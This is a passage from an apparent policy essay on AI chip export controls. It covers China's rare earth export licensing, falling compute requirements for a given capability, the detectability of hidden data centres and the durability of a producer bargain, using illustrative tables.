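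*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a wider count, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Most of those probably belong to small, legitimate owners, so the figure is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, not an estimate of how many were smuggled.

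### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoint. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earth metals and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in cars, missiles and chipmaking tools. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets within weeks, which helps explain the American concession on H20 chips that July.

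In October 2025 China went further and copied the American method. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, and Beijing would judge uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. The following month, as part of its trade truce with Washington, China suspended these rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the licence requirement of April 2025, so Beijing could still delay deliveries to a particular company or country.

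China can choose which members of the group to punish, which is awkward when their stakes are unequal. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and other military buyers. The United States could pay an ally for lost orders, but it could not quickly replace any magnets China withheld.

China's leverage from rare earths can weaken too. In the model of economic coercion by Clayton and colleagues, a supplier with 90 per cent of a hard-to-replace import can multiply its effective price by about 19, while one with 70 per cent can multiply it by about 5. These figures assume that rare earths are as hard to replace as financial services, because no one has measured this for rare earths. The US Defense Department bought a stake in an American rare earth company in 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, but new refineries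 take years to build. Until they open, Beijing can penalize the five for any restriction they agree on.

### Fewer chips for the same capability

Even if China never builds an EUV machine, the restrictions could lose much of their force, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would compound to 36-fold in two years.

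The starting point is also lower than public estimates had typically suggested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that people often use as a unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. It would therefore take about 32,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in three months. The table applies the sixfold rate and compares the results with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detecting a data centre of each size.

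| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for three months | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Large cooling plant that satellites can see |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | Below the size that satellites reliably find |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | Cooling much like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | Fits in two shipping containers |

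The 1.12 million chips attributed to China would be enough for the first row many times over, even if most were weaker than an H100. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, each worth a little more than two H100s, would nearly be enough for the second. Denying China new chips therefore cannot stop it from training a system as capable as one of today's.

The controls may still keep China behind. More efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, and the frontier will have moved by the time China catches up with today's models. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. They also need chips to serve their customers. A policy meant to preserve an American lead can therefore work for some time despite the trend in the table. To keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, the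 members of an agreement would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power.

### Which controls weaken

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked which parts of such an agreement would fail as the limit came down. The search for hidden data centres fails first. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that hid its chips might conceal 10,000 or more even today.

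Controls on chip factories weaken later. When a dangerous system needs fewer and simpler chips, a secret factory becomes easier to build, though still easier to find than the data centre it supplies. Tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site holds up best, because inspectors follow each chip whatever the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only what is technically possible, but governments might refuse inspectors long before the technology failed.

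The five producers are well placed to do that tracking, but it works only for chips that have not yet left the factory. Every year without a registry adds millions of chips that somebody would later have to find, and finding them depends on host governments that may not belong to the group.

### Olson's test as the chokepoints weaken

In the invented example, smuggling, falling compute needs and China's substitution all reduce both the American gain and the group's. Retaliation and the search for smaller data centres raise the cost. Suppose the gains halve, the cost rises from 8 to 12, or both.

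| Situation | American gain | Group's gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 18 | 8 | The United States pays alone |
| Gains halve | 5 | 9 | 8 | Worth having, but only if several states pay |
| Cost rises by half | 10 | 18 | 12 | Worth having, but only if several states pay |
| Both | 5 | 9 | 12 | Not worth having |

Either change alone turns a privileged group into an intermediate one. The United States would then need its allies to contribute just when the restriction had become less valuable to them.

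Substitution also gives the producers less time to benefit from a bargain. If China has a one-in-three chance each year of replacing a foreign etching tool, a government in the earlier repeated game refrains from selling only if the others would respond within a year. For EUV, an average wait of twelve years implies a one-in-twelve chance each year, which raises the discount factor from 0.63 for etching to about 0.87. Governments would then refrain from selling even if the others took four years to respond. A bargain among the producers could therefore last longest in lithography, while members have the most reason to sell etching tools before China replaces them.

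A worldwide limit on AI already needs China's cooperation. That need will grow as China learns to make its own chipmaking tools and memory and becomes able to supply other countries with finished chips.
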